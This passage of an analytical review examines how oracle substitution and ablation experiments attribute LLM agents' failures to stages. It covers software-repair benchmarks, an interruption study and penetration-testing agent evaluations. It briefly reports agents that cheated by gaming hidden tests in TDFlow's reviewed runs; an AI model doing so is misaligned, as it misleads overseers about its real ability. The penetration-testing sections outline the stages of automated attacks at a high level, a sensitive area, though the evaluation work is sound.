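Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, apply the Shapley value to agents in a benchmark called CapaBench. Their agent has four modules: planning, reasoning, action and reflection on mistakes. A small model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, runs all four by default. The researchers let a second model take over some of the modules and measure the success rate for all 16 combinations. The value of module i is

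φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other modules, |S| is the number of modules in that set, n is the total number of modules, and v is the success rate when the second model runs the modules in the set. With four modules, the gain from replacing module i first has a weight of one quarter, and so does the gain from replacing it last. Each of the six cases in between has a weight of one twelfth.

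The algebra results show why the combinations matter. With Llama in every module, the agent solved 21.6% of the problems. Replacing Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in planning alone lowered the rate to 18.4%, although the paper's text describes this as an improvement. The rate was 63.2% with Claude in planning and action, and 78.0% with Claude in planning, reasoning and action. Across all the mathematics tasks, Claude's planning had a positive Shapley value of 0.038. A module's average contribution can therefore be positive even if installing it alone lowers the success rate in one group of tasks.

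Yang and colleagues also claim that modules with high Shapley values consistently bring predictable gains when combined. To support this, they built a mixture of high-value modules from nine models for each of seven types of task and compared it with the models on their own:

| Task | Best single model | Chosen mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online shopping | 37.50% | 43.31% |
| Navigation planning | 71.90% | 74.42% |
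| Ticket ordering | 62.85% | 67.18% |
| Mathematics | 86.60% | 83.80% |
| Theorem proving | 85.29% | 86.79% |
| Robot cooperation | 92.63% | 92.63% |
| Operating system | 60.78% | 60.78% |

The mixture won four times, tied twice and lost once. This is a useful record for choosing modules, but "consistently" is too strong. Some of the wins are also small given the number of tasks. The shopping set has only 110 tasks, so the 5.8-point lead there amounts to about six tasks. In robot cooperation, Claude had the highest value for every module, so the combination of the best modules was just Claude.

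The comparison is also a limited test of prediction. Nine models and four modules allow 6,561 mixtures, and the chosen mixture could beat the single models without being near the best of these. Each set of 16 combinations pairs one test model with Llama, so the values don't directly measure how well one strong model's plans suit another strong model's actions. That could explain the loss in mathematics.

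With the default model changed to GPT-3.5 Turbo on the robot tasks, 92% of model pairs kept the same order for reasoning and 86% did for action. Only 58% did for reflection, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

CapaBench replaces one model with another and never supplies a correct answer, so it is not oracle substitution. Its low values for reflection almost everywhere could therefore mean that reflection matters little or that the models do it badly. Yang and colleagues partly attribute the low values to the models, noting that a model without outside help may fail to identify what caused its errors. Supplying correct diagnoses of those errors would have tested this explanation.

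### How large the interactions are in practice

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) used a form of ablation, testing all 32 on/off combinations of five scaffold components: planning instructions, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On questions that require facts from several articles, a small Llama model with tools alone scored 0.284 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding only structured reasoning lowered the score to 0.217, and adding only reflection lowered it to 0.212. Adding both gave 0.271, almost as good as tools alone. By the formula, the interaction is +0.126.

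Those scores come from a single run of 100 questions. Liu repeated the main combinations with ten different random seeds, and the averages were 0.233 for tools alone, 0.215 with reasoning, 0.193 with reflection and 0.220 with both. These averages give an interaction of +0.045, about a third of the first estimate. An interaction combines the random error of four scores, so a large value from one run may shrink a lot with more runs.

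Liu also found that a simple model, which gives each component a fixed effect and ignores interactions, explained 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores. Most of that variation came from whether the agent had tools. Combinations with tools averaged 0.204 and those without averaged 0.043, partly because agents without tools lacked the standard way to submit an answer. A model can fit that difference well and still miss how the other components affect one another, so the 91.6% figure is not strong evidence that interactions are unimportant.

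The paper's warning against adding components one at a time is less convincing. Liu says that on a set of school mathematics problems, this procedure would stop at tools alone, with an accuracy of 0.22, and miss the best combination, which scores 0.43. But in the published results, tools with reflection score 0.33, so the procedure would have continued, and adding structured reasoning next would have reached 0.43.

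*From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is a closer match to oracle substitution. It studies how models answer questions when their sources disagree. The model judges each document, identifies the type of conflict among them, and then writes an answer or declines to give one. The researchers added the correct conflict type to the model's input, then correct notes on each document, then both. The benchmark has 736 questions, and its scores run from 0 to 1.

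For models trained on this three-stage procedure, supplying the correct conflict type raised the score for handling the conflict appropriately by an average of 0.013. Supplying the correct notes improved every measure of whether the answer was based on the documents and cited them. On every measure, the effect of supplying both was within 0.010 of the sum of their separate effects. Mishra and colleagues take this as support for treating the stages as separable.

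The result is weaker than it looks, because the paper treats any difference below 0.034 as uninformative for a single model and prompt. A gain of 0.013 leaves little room for a visible interaction. The trained models also already made the right choice between answering and declining 93% to 98% of the time, so a correct answer could do little to improve that decision.

For models without the special training, however, the correct information lowered most scores. Giving them the conflict type alone reduced their score for grounding answers in the documents by 0.238. These models had not learned how to use the correct label. A negative substitution gain may therefore reflect how well a model can use a supplied answer, as well as how much the stage matters.

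*EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports what seems to be a clear interaction between two stages of a system that repairs security flaws in software. One team of agents diagnoses the flaw, and another writes and checks the patch. Each team includes a reviewer that can send work back. The full system succeeded on 73.04% of 230 repair tasks. Replacing the diagnosis team with a single agent lowered the success rate by 3.91 percentage points, and replacing the patching team with a single agent lowered it by 5.21. Using one agent for everything lowered it by 12.17 points, more than the 9.12-point sum of the separate losses. Shi and colleagues conclude that the two stages reinforce each other.

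The same four success rates can also be read as gains over the single agent, which solved 60.87% of the tasks. Adding the diagnosis team raised the rate by 6.96 points, adding the patching team raised it by 8.26, and adding both raised it by 12.17, less than the sum of the separate gains, 15.22. The interaction formula gives 73.04 − 67.83 − 69.13 + 60.87 = −3.05 points. A negative interaction also fits the researchers' explanation that one team's reviewer can catch an error the other has missed. Because the two teams partly do the same job, adding both helps less than the sum of the separate gains, and removing both hurts more than the sum of the separate losses.

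Even this conclusion is uncertain. An interaction of 3.05 points corresponds to seven of the 230 tasks, and its standard error would be about six points if the runs were independent. The single-agent condition may also have changed something besides the two teams, because its scores are identical, overall and in each programming language, to those the paper reports for OpenCode, an existing programming agent, running on the same model.

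## Whether the supplied answer stands in for the skill

Suppose the museum agent answers far more questions once evaluators give it the right documents, and its later stages work well enough for masking not to matter. It is natural to conclude that poor searching was holding the agent back. Strictly, though, the experiment shows only that having the documents helped. To turn that into a claim about the agent's skill, evaluators have to assume five things:

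1. The supplied answer contains no more than the stage itself would have produced.
2. A real agent could reach that answer from the information it has.
3. The agent uses the supplied answer as it would use its own work.
4. The stage has one right answer.
5. The agent works in stages at all.

Any of these assumptions can be false. An evaluator who highlights the two visitor figures has also done some of the next stage's work, a problem known as leakage. If the museum never filed its 2023 report, the agent could not have found it, however well it searched. The agent might ignore the supplied documents, or rely on them more than it would on documents it found itself. Two reports might count visitors differently, so that both figures are right. If the agent goes back to the folder while writing its reply, there is no single search for the evaluator to replace.

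Much of the evidence on these assumptions comes from agents that repair software. Programmers have already fixed the bugs these agents are given, so evaluators can take the correct answers from those fixes.

### Five kinds of help for a software agent

The researchers behind *ORACLE-SWE*, at Microsoft and Georgia Tech, used 1,243 tasks from three benchmarks: 459 from SWE-bench Verified, 353 from SWE-bench Live and 431 from SWE-bench Pro. In each task the agent receives a program's code and a written description of a problem, and has to change the code. Tests that the agent normally can't see then decide whether it succeeded. The researchers extracted five kinds of correct information:

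- Reproduction tests, which fail on the original program and pass once someone has made the right change.
- Regression tests, which check that the change has not broken anything else.
- Edit location, meaning the places in the code that the correct fix changes.
- Execution context, meaning the chain of functions that runs on the way to the fault, with the surrounding code.
- API usage, meaning the functions that the correct fix calls.

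The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded. They ran in SWE-agent, a simple scaffold with a command line and a file editor. The researchers avoided more elaborate scaffolds such as Claude Code, whose design might make them benefit more from some kinds of information than from others.

Every kind of information raised the success rate. The paper breaks the results down by type of task, where refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does:

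| Information supplied | Fixing bugs | Adding features | Refactoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.2% | 13.3% | 28.4% |
| Regression tests | 29.2% | 15.6% | 29.9% |
| Edit location | 37.1% | 21.6% | 39.0% |
| API usage | 37.7% | 21.2% | 50.0% |
| Execution context | 39.8% | 22.6% | 40.9% |
| Reproduction tests | 67.3% | 59.5% | 70.4% |

Reproduction tests ranked first by a wide margin and regression tests ranked last on all three benchmarks and for all three task types. The researchers describe the whole ranking as consistent across task types, but the order of the middle three varied. For example, API usage ranked second for refactoring and fourth for new features. Edit location did better on SWE-bench Verified than on the other two benchmarks.

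The researchers also supplied the information in pairs. Execution context shows how much the value of a second piece depends on what it is:

| Information supplied | GPT-4o on Verified | GPT-5 on Pro (Python tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Execution context alone | 39.4% | 31.7% |
| With regression tests | 39.8% | 31.8% |
| With edit location | 44.0% | 34.1% |
| With API usage | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| With reproduction tests | 64.9% | 79.1% |

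Every pair that included reproduction tests beat every pair that did not. For GPT-5 on the Python tasks, the pairs with these tests scored between 56.8% and 80.0%, and the others between 29.1% and 48.2%. The results also suggest a positive interaction between edit location and reproduction tests. Edit location added only 2.4 points to execution context, but it reached 80.0% when paired with reproduction tests, compared with 56.8% for reproduction and regression tests together. Knowing where to make a change seems to help an agent more when it can check whether the change works.

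With all five kinds of information, the agents solved at least 97% of the tasks in each of the four combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers tested this way. Swapping the order of two items in the instructions changed the results by less than 2%. This suggests that the wording of the instructions had little effect, but it does not establish which item caused the improvement in cumulative substitution.

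### Leakage

The reproduction tests are the same ones the benchmark uses to decide whether the agent has succeeded. The official rules keep them out of the agent's copy of the program, but the researchers put them in, told the agent which ones it had to pass, and let it run them any number of times.

One of the paper's examples, from the web framework Django, shows how much such tests can reveal. The task is to add a setting that lets programmers choose the code attached to an error. The tests refer to the setting as `violation_error_code` and check the value it returns. A programmer who gave the setting a different name could solve the problem and still fail the tests, but an agent that can see the tests can read the name from them.

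The most obvious worry is that agents cheat, for example by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs. *ORACLE-SWE* reports a manual review of 50 of the agents' solutions, which found none that deliberately got round the tests. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger check on its own system, which also works from human-written tests. Three trained programmers inspected 800 runs and found seven cases of cheating, which the paper counted as failures.

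These checks are good evidence against cheating, but an honest agent can benefit from leakage too. If the description of a problem is ambiguous, the tests show the agent what the programmers wanted. *ORACLE-SWE* acknowledges that natural-language descriptions are often ambiguous and that the tests may leak the benchmark's criteria. It classifies the content of a reproduction test as "task requirements" and the ability needed to produce one as task understanding. A large gain from the tests could therefore mean that the agent failed to understand the description, or that the description left something out. The second explanation seems especially plausible for new features, where the tests raised the success rate from 13.3% to 59.5%.

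On SWE-bench Verified, Han and colleagues' system solved 94.3% of tasks with human-written tests and 68.0% when it had to write its own. Missing requirements probably don't explain most of that difference, because people have confirmed that the tasks can be solved from their descriptions alone. The tests can still make such tasks much easier.

The API information contains part of the solution, because it lists every function call that the correct fix adds or changes, with its arguments and the approximate line where it belongs. Some of its gain must therefore come from code the agent no longer has to write. The researchers were stricter with execution context, removing any code that belonged to the tests.

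Even execution context varied in content. Some faults stop the program with an error message, such as a warning that a list is too short, and the crash record shows where and why it failed. Other faults only produce a wrong result, so the researchers had to record the chain of functions themselves. GPT-5 solved 64.0% of the SWE-bench Live tasks with a natural crash record and 39.9% of those without. The researchers credit the error messages, but the two groups contain different tasks, and faults that crash a program may be easier to fix.

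### Whether a real agent could find the answer

Sometimes no agent, however skilled, could work out the correct answer. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) studies agents that rely on stored information that may be out of date. Before its first check, the agent sees the same thing whether or not one crucial fact has changed, so it must behave the same way in both cases. Blaming it for the wrong choice in one case would mistake unavoidable uncertainty for a bad decision.

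The researchers therefore use two references. The first has access to the hidden truth, and they use it for tasks such as checking which facts the agent should have looked up. The second makes the best possible decision from what the agent could know, and they compare the agent's decisions with it. They call their oracle substitutions "diagnostic upper bounds, not deployable variants".

The *ORACLE-SWE* researchers approached the problem by replacing the oracle with a stronger model. In the first stage, the stronger model had 50 steps to work out one of the five kinds of information from the problem description and the code, without seeing the answer. In the second, the weaker model had 70 steps to solve the task with the stronger model's findings. GPT-5 helped GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped GPT-5 on the rest. The gains over the weaker model working alone, in percentage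 points, were:

| Finding passed on | Verified | Live | Pro (Python) | Pro (Go) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression tests | +4 | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Edit location | +12 | +8 | +6 | +6 |
| API usage | +8 | +14 | +11 | +12 |
| Execution context | +14 | +14 | +9 | +10 |
| Reproduction tests | +26 | +24 | +28 | +19 |

The experiment with tests written by a stronger model is the paper's best reply to the objection about leakage. That model had to write its tests from the description, so it could not pass on the benchmark's hidden criteria, and reproduction tests still ranked first every time. The gains were 19 to 28 points, well below the 42 to 46 points from the real tests in the breakdown by task type. The two comparisons cover different sets of tasks, but the drop is what one would expect if the real tests leak some information and models also write imperfect tests.

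The researchers ran this check on a random sample of 100 tasks from each dataset to save money, so each percentage point in the table is a single task. Chance could easily explain the order of the middle three, but it could hardly explain the lead of the reproduction tests.

Supplying the tests also changes more than the information the weaker model has, because it divides the work between two models. With reproduction tests from the stronger model, the weaker one did better than the stronger model working alone. On every benchmark, the pair could solve more than four tasks that neither model solved alone. The researchers see this as a promising way to combine models. The result also suggests that dividing the work may itself help, perhaps because the second model starts with a clean record and a clear target. The baselines were single models doing the whole task, so they don't show how much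 of the gain came from better tests and how much from dividing the work.

Han and colleagues offer a different argument that real agents can reach the right answer. In their system, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the tests and GPT-5 did the rest. On tasks where all the model-written tests were valid, meaning they failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one, the system solved 93.3%, almost the same rate as with human-written tests. The researchers conclude that who writes a test makes no difference as long as it captures the fault. But those tasks are probably the ones the model understands best, so it might have done well on them anyway. The result is evidence that good model-written tests are enough on those tasks, but not that better tests would bring the others up to 93%.

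### Whether the agent uses the answer

Evaluators usually assume that an agent given the right answer will use it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by leaving complete solutions where agents would come across them. On two benchmarks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs such as managing emails and calendars, it was a command described as returning the complete solution to the task.

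A perfect answer to the whole task should have taken the success rate close to 100%. For the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the results were:

| Benchmark | Without the solution | With the solution available | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench | 44.5% | 55.9% | 11.4 points |
| AppWorld | 40.5% | 43.1% | 2.6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 45.9% | 46.9% | 1.0 point |

On AppWorld, the model saw the description of the command in 97.54% of runs and used the command in 0.53%. Engländer and colleagues had another model read the records of runs in which the agent ignored a solution, and it found no case of an agent avoiding the solution because it suspected a trap. When they put the solution in the user's instructions or in the agent's first step of reasoning, agents used it and succeeded much more often. A small gain from substitution can therefore mean that the agent overlooked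 the answer, even if the answer would have solved the whole task.

The opening instructions in *ORACLE-SWE* present the supplied information as the trustworthy work of a colleague, which makes it hard to miss but may also inflate the measured gain. An agent that had found a likely location by itself might double-check it or keep looking elsewhere. The agents in the experiment were told they could trust the information, so part of the gain may come from certainty.

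A supplied answer is also tidier than the agent's own notes. *Aegis* (2025) examines cases in which agents had gathered the information they needed but used it wrongly. When the researchers gave the model only the essential information for the failed step, it consistently got the step right. They attribute the earlier errors to distraction by the rest of the record. If evaluators hand such an agent a short, correct summary, its score may rise even though it had found the facts without help, so they would be wrong to conclude that it can't search.

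How well an agent uses an answer also depends on its scaffold. Han and colleagues gave five systems, all running GPT-4.1, the same human-written tests for the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. Success ranged from 47.8% to 88.8%, and SWE-agent, the scaffold used in the Microsoft and Georgia Tech experiment, scored 49.0%. The comparison is not exact, because technical failures removed 99 tasks from the lowest score and 22 from the highest, but a range of about 40 points is still too large to ignore. With the same correct tests, the same model may seem limited by its ability to repair code in one scaffold and close to perfect in another.

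### The cost of interrupting

Evaluators who supply an answer mid-run also interrupt the agent, which can change the result. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, studied a related interruption, in which a small model monitors an agent and predicts whether it will fail. When the model predicts failure, the scaffold either undoes the agent's last action and lets it try again, or adds a warning to the agent's record.

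Some interruptions rescue failing runs and others ruin runs that would have succeeded. If p is the share of runs that fail without interruption, r the share of those that interruption rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins, the change in the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d.

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, one model failed 89% of the time. Interruption turned about 12% of its failures into successes, but also turned about 56% of its successes into failures. The formula still gives a gain of about 4.5 points, because the model had so few successes to lose. In the full test of 202 tasks, the largest statistically significant gain was 2.8 points.

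On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, agents succeed more often, so interruptions can spoil more runs that would have succeeded. Interruption lowered the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%, even though the failure predictor was very accurate. The damage came from interruptions at the very start of a run. In one case, another agent immediately gave the correct Cantonese slang word for a Westerner, "gweilo". After three interruptions, it answered in Chinese characters instead of the English spelling the question called for, and failed.

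Vasudev and colleagues also calculated the effect of perfect prediction, with the scaffold interrupting only runs that were going to fail. The three models' success rates on HotPotQA would rise by 7.7, 4.7 and 4.0 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would raise them by 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points. The researchers conclude that correcting an agent midway has an inherent drawback that better prediction cannot remove.

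The study's formula suggests a somewhat different explanation for the low ceiling. With perfect prediction, nobody interrupts a successful run, so the second term disappears and the gain is p × r. The gains are small because interruption rescued only 11% to 18% of the failing runs. This is not very surprising, since the agent learned only that something was wrong and had to work out what to do instead. A correct answer for a stage would give it much more information. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much correct answers can help, but it is a good reason to count the runs that a substitution ruins as well as those it rescues. Supplying the answer at the start avoids the interruption.

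### One right answer and separate stages

Software problems often have several good solutions, but an oracle based on one programmer's fix contains only one of them. *ORACLE-SWE* instructed agents given edit locations to change every place on the list and nothing else, and agents given API usage to use all the listed functions with exactly the same arguments. An agent with a different but workable plan had to drop it, which could make these kinds of information look less useful than they are. Reproduction tests allow any change that passes them, which may have contributed to their lead.

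Whether agents have stages is partly a matter of degree. *ORACLE-SWE* cites an analysis by Bouzenia and Pradel, who found that different repair agents tend to go through the same three phases: finding the relevant code, editing it and running tests. But *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that agents spread test writing over more of the run on problems they fail to solve. The stages therefore seem to blur most in failed runs, which are the ones evaluators want to diagnose.

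Supplying the answer for one stage also changes what agents do in other stages. In the Microsoft and Georgia Tech experiment, giving agents reproduction tests cut their average number of test runs per task from 11.5 to 4.7, files read from 8.0 to 4.4, and edits from 8.8 to 6.2. The tests evidently helped them search and edit too, so the gain does not come from a single stage.

A fixed sequence of stages makes it easier to attribute a gain to one stage, but it can also cause part of the weakness being measured. Han and colleagues designed their system so that it can't change its tests after writing them, which means a wrong test misdirects every later stage. They give this as the main reason the system does worse than other leading systems when it writes its own tests. Some of the 26-point gap between human-written and model-written tests may therefore come from the system's inability to correct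 a bad test, and an agent that could revise its tests might lose less.

### Gains above 100% and gains of zero

Evaluators sometimes report a gain as a share of the possible improvement. To do so, they need to know how much improvement is possible. In *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, Alzahrani (2026) shows how this calculation can go wrong with an agent that invests money in a simulated market. The agent contains no language model. One component estimates whether the market is rising, stagnating or in crisis, another generates possible future returns, and a third chooses how much to invest in each asset. Because the market is simulated, Alzahrani knows its true state and can replace components with perfect versions.

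The measure of success is the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much returns fluctuate. The agent scored 0.465, and a reference strategy that knew the true state of the market scored 1.023. When Alzahrani bypassed the generator and supplied accurate scenarios, the agent's score rose to 1.141, an increase equal to 121% of the gap between the agent and the reference. The agent could beat the reference once it had good scenarios because its third component used a more complex rule for choosing investments. Success rates are a safer measure because they can't exceed 100%, but the best rate an agent could reach may be much lower.

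The value of a perfect answer also depends on what the agent can do with it. When the only choice was between two fixed portfolios, knowing the true state of the market added 0.07 to the Sharpe ratio, with a margin of error of 0.08. With a separate portfolio for each state, the same knowledge added 0.28. An evaluator who tested only the first version might have concluded that the information was nearly useless.

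Alzahrani is similarly cautious about gains of zero. Giving the generator the true market state made no clear difference, even though the agent's own estimates of it were poor. But the generator reproduced only 29% of the real difference in average returns between rising markets and crises, so most of the information never reached the component that chose the investments. Because this may have hidden a benefit, Alzahrani calls the question of whether better estimates would help "unresolved".

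## Two studies of penetration-testing agents

In penetration testing, the owner of a computer system lets specialists attack it to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. The work suits oracle substitution because it divides fairly naturally into stages, and experts can write down a correct answer for most of them. Two studies come close to the full procedure. PentestEval replaces stages cumulatively, and a 2026 study of five agent frameworks supplies the correct result of reconnaissance whenever an agent gets it wrong. All the models are now old, so the scores are no guide to what current models can do, but it still matters whether they support the researchers' conclusions about which stages were bottlenecks.

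### PentestEval's stage scores

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) has six stages and uses 12 practice targets built from real security incidents and professional test reports. Fixed software tools first collect information about the target, without a language model. The model then gathers possible weaknesses, filters out those that don't apply, decides which to try next, writes code or a command to exploit it, and revises that code if it won't run.

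Three experienced testers created the answer key by working separately on each target until they had completed an attack. A panel of five experts re-tested their solutions, merged them and voted on conflicts. This produced 346 tasks covering all the stages. To score a stage, the researchers gave each model the experts' answer to the previous stage. They tested nine models, none newer than August 2025.

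| Stage | Average of nine models | GPT-4o | What the score measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakness gathering | 0.29 | 0.39 | Overlap with the experts' list |
| Weakness filtering | 0.55 | 0.65 | Overlap with the experts' selection |
| Attack decision-making | 0.25 | 0.27 | Agreement with the experts' priorities |
| Exploit generation | 0.26 | 0.27 | Share of exploits that have the intended effect |
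| Exploit revision | 0.60 | 0.58 | Share of faulty exploits that run after revision |

Yang, Cheng and colleagues call attack decision-making a major bottleneck, partly because the models barely outperformed a simple ranking by published severity ratings, which scored 0.245. But the five scores are on different scales, so the subskill with the lowest score isn't necessarily the weakest.

For gathering and filtering, the score is the number of items on both the model's list and the experts' list, divided by the number on either. If each list has four weaknesses and they share two, the score is 2/6, or 0.33. A model can lose points for listing extra items, even harmless ones.

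The decision-making score is stricter. It multiplies the correlation between the model's ranking and the experts' ranking by the overlap between their top choices. On one target, the model Qwen-Plus ranked the weaknesses almost exactly as the experts did, with a correlation of 0.976. But the experts had tied three weaknesses for first, and Qwen-Plus put only one of them first. Its score therefore fell to 0.325, even though it had found a good next move and an attacker needs only one.

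Exploit revision looks like the models' best stage, but its score only measures whether the code runs, and code can run without achieving anything. In exploit generation, Claude 3.7 tied for the lowest score, 0.11, but a length limit may have cut some of its programs short. The researchers limited its replies to 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), while letting most of the other models write as much as they could.

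Multiplying GPT-4o's first four scores gives about 0.02, but GPT-4o succeeded in 31% of runs when it did the whole task. So the scores are not success rates like those in the three-stage chain, and only a substitution experiment can show how much each stage affects the final result.

### Replacing PentestEval's stages in order

For that experiment the researchers ran an August 2024 version of GPT-4o through a fixed pipeline that passes each stage's output to the next. They first supplied the experts' list of weaknesses, then added the filtered list, then the experts' priorities. They did not supply exploits, because a correct exploit is already a successful attack. Each condition had 36 runs, three on each of the 12 targets. A target counted as a full success if all three runs succeeded and as a partial success if one or two did.

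| Correct answers supplied | Reported success rate | Rise over previous step | Full and partial successes | Rate those counts allow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.31 | | 3 and 1 | 0.28 to 0.31 |
| Gathering | 0.50 | 0.19 | 5 and 5 | 0.56 to 0.69 |
| Gathering and filtering | 0.53 | 0.03 | 5 and 6 | 0.58 to 0.75 |
| Gathering, filtering and decisions | 0.67 | 0.14 | 7 and 5 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

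Adding the correct answer for decision-making raises the rate by 0.14, less than the 0.19 gained from gathering. Yang, Cheng and colleagues write that the largest improvement appears once the correct answers include decision-making, because 0.67 is more than double the unaided rate, but that comparison measures the combined effect of three correct answers.

The 0.14 gain from correct decisions was measured with the first two stages already corrected, and in a cumulative design each gain depends on the order of the repairs. The researchers never replaced filtering or decision-making alone, so nobody knows how much either would improve the unaided pipeline. Finding out would probably take new work from experts, because their existing priorities rank the weaknesses on their own list, and GPT-4o's list was different.

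With the first three answers correct, the pipeline still failed a third of the time, which the paper attributes to exploit generation. The researchers could not substitute perfect exploits, but if the paper is right, doing so would raise the success rate by the remaining 0.33, far more than any other substitution.

However, these rates are inconsistent with the counts of full and partial successes. Five full successes make 15 successful runs, and five partial ones add at least five more. That is at least 20 of 36, or 0.56, but the paper reports 0.50. The other two conditions with supplied answers have the same problem, and only the unaided rate is consistent with its counts.

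The error changes which step is largest. Based on the counts, gathering adds between 0.25 and 0.39 and the gap left for exploits is between 0.14 and 0.28, so gathering would almost certainly be the largest step. Based on the reported rates, exploit generation would be the largest. Decision-making isn't the largest in either case, except under one extreme combination of the partial successes.

GPT-4o scored 67% with three correct answers, even though only 27% of its exploits worked in the separate test. This is probably because the pipeline writes an exploit for every weakness it has selected and allows up to five revisions of each, and one working route is enough.

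The pipeline can't go back to an earlier stage, which may have inflated the early gains, as it may have done in Han and colleagues' software-repair system. But flexibility did not help GPT-4o much here. Two existing autonomous systems using the same model succeeded in only 3% and 6% of runs, although they also had different limits on how long they could run. The revised paper sensibly restricts its main conclusion to the fixed pipeline.

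The correct answers may also include information that a good model could not have worked out. One target depends on a flaw with no public record, and none of the nine models identified it. Supplying that flaw measures how much knowing it helps, but no model could have found it by searching public sources better. The testers had also completed each attack before the answer key was final, so their priorities may benefit from hindsight.

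Leakage is easier to see in a smaller experiment on decision-making alone. When the researchers told the models the correct goal of each step in the attack, the average decision-making score rose from 0.25 to 0.50. They take this to mean that the models have trouble setting intermediate goals. That is plausible, but a correct goal also rules out many of the weaknesses the model is supposed to rank. They measured only the decision-making score, so the experiment doesn't show how many more attacks would have succeeded.

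### Supplying the result of reconnaissance

*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the task in two so that failed reconnaissance doesn't mask an agent's ability to exploit a weakness. In reconnaissance, the agent examines a test system and has to name its vulnerability. If it fails, the researchers pause the run and insert the correct name. Either way, the agent then attempts the exploitation.

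They built 70 test systems, each with a publicly known vulnerability. The agents worked both with and without a knowledge base of verified information, which included standard examples of how known vulnerabilities work. The broadest comparison covers five open-source frameworks, which are scaffolds for penetration testing. All of them ran Gemini 3 Pro on the same 50 systems:

| Framework | Reconnaissance, with knowledge base | Exploitation, with knowledge base | Reconnaissance, without | Exploitation, without |
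| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hexstrike-AI | 90% | 90% | 54% | 66% |
| CyberStrikeAI | 86% | 80% | 58% | 58% |
| RedAmon | 86% | 74% | 56% | 58% |
| Decepticon | 88% | 70% | 48% | 48% |
| NeuroSploit | 84% | 62% | 52% | 54% |
| Average | 86.8% | 75.2% | 53.6% | 56.8% |

Yu and colleagues report a "substantial capability gap" and conclude that reconnaissance is the bottleneck. Agents exploit up to 90% of the systems when given accurate information, while their own reconnaissance levels off at about 50%. But the 90% is the best framework's exploitation score with the knowledge base, and the 50% describes reconnaissance without it.

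The headline gap of 40 points between exploitation and reconnaissance is much smaller when both are tested under the same conditions. With the knowledge base, Hexstrike-AI scored 90% at both. Without it, Hexstrike-AI scored 66% at exploitation and 54% at reconnaissance, a gap of 12 points. The other four frameworks' scores at the two skills differed by at most two points without the knowledge base.

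With the knowledge base, the supposed bottleneck moves from reconnaissance to exploitation. RedAmon, Decepticon and NeuroSploit scored 12, 18 and 22 points lower on exploitation than on reconnaissance. RedAmon's gap is only six systems and could be chance, but the other two gaps are less likely to be. The knowledge base raised reconnaissance by 33 points on average and exploitation by 18, which made reconnaissance the stronger stage instead of the weaker one.

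The same thing happened when the researchers ran two of the frameworks on all 70 systems with two different models. With the knowledge base, exploitation scored lower than reconnaissance in all four combinations of framework and model. Without it, exploitation scored lower in two combinations and reconnaissance in the other two. Which stage limits these agents therefore depends on what else they are given.

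The scores in the table are also not substitution gains. For a gain, one needs the rate at which agents both named the vulnerability and exploited it unaided, and the paper doesn't give that rate. It does mention 51 "masking instances" without the knowledge base, in which an agent failed at reconnaissance but exploited the system after learning the right name. If these come from the five frameworks' 250 tests, as their place in the paper suggests, the missing figures follow by subtraction:

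| Without the knowledge base | Exploited | Not exploited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent named the vulnerability itself | 91 | 43 |
| Researchers supplied the name | 51 | 65 |

Unaided, the agents would have completed 91 of 250 tests, or 36.4%. With correct reconnaissance they would have completed 142, or 56.8%, a substitution gain of about 20 points. Perfect exploitation would instead have added the 43 tests in which the agent knew the vulnerability but couldn't use it, a gain of about 17 points. The two gains differ by eight tests, which is too few to rank the stages.

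In the remaining 65 tests, the agent failed at both stages, so neither repair alone would have been enough. These tests make up 26% of the total, which is also the interaction effect between the two stages. That effect is larger than the gain from repairing either stage alone.

The table also shows that agents exploited a vulnerability 68% of the time when they had named it themselves, but 44% of the time when the researchers supplied the name. Systems that are hard to diagnose are probably also hard to exploit. An evaluator who assumed that the two stages were independent, and applied the 68% to every system, would have expected correct reconnaissance to add about 32 points instead of the actual 20.

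The reconnaissance scores may understate what the agents had noticed. An agent passed this stage only if it gave the right identifier from the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so one that understood the problem but gave the wrong identifier counted as a failure.

The supplied name can also help with the next stage, exploitation. An agent with the knowledge base can use the name to look up a matching example, and then mostly has to adapt that example. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their results show how much the models depend on earlier examples. For future tests, they suggest supplying a more general description of the weakness that does not point to a known solution.

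### When general guidance helped little

The knowledge base added 18 points to exploitation in that study, but another kind of supplied knowledge had much less effect. In *STRIATUM-CTF*, Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 15 capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice problems in which the solver must break into a program or website and recover a hidden piece of text. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had an hour per attempt. The researchers varied only the written guidance it received. The agent attempted each challenge three times with each version of the guidance, for 180 runs in all.

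| Guidance supplied | Length in tokens | Runs solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptions of the tools only | 591 | 35 of 45 (77.8%) |
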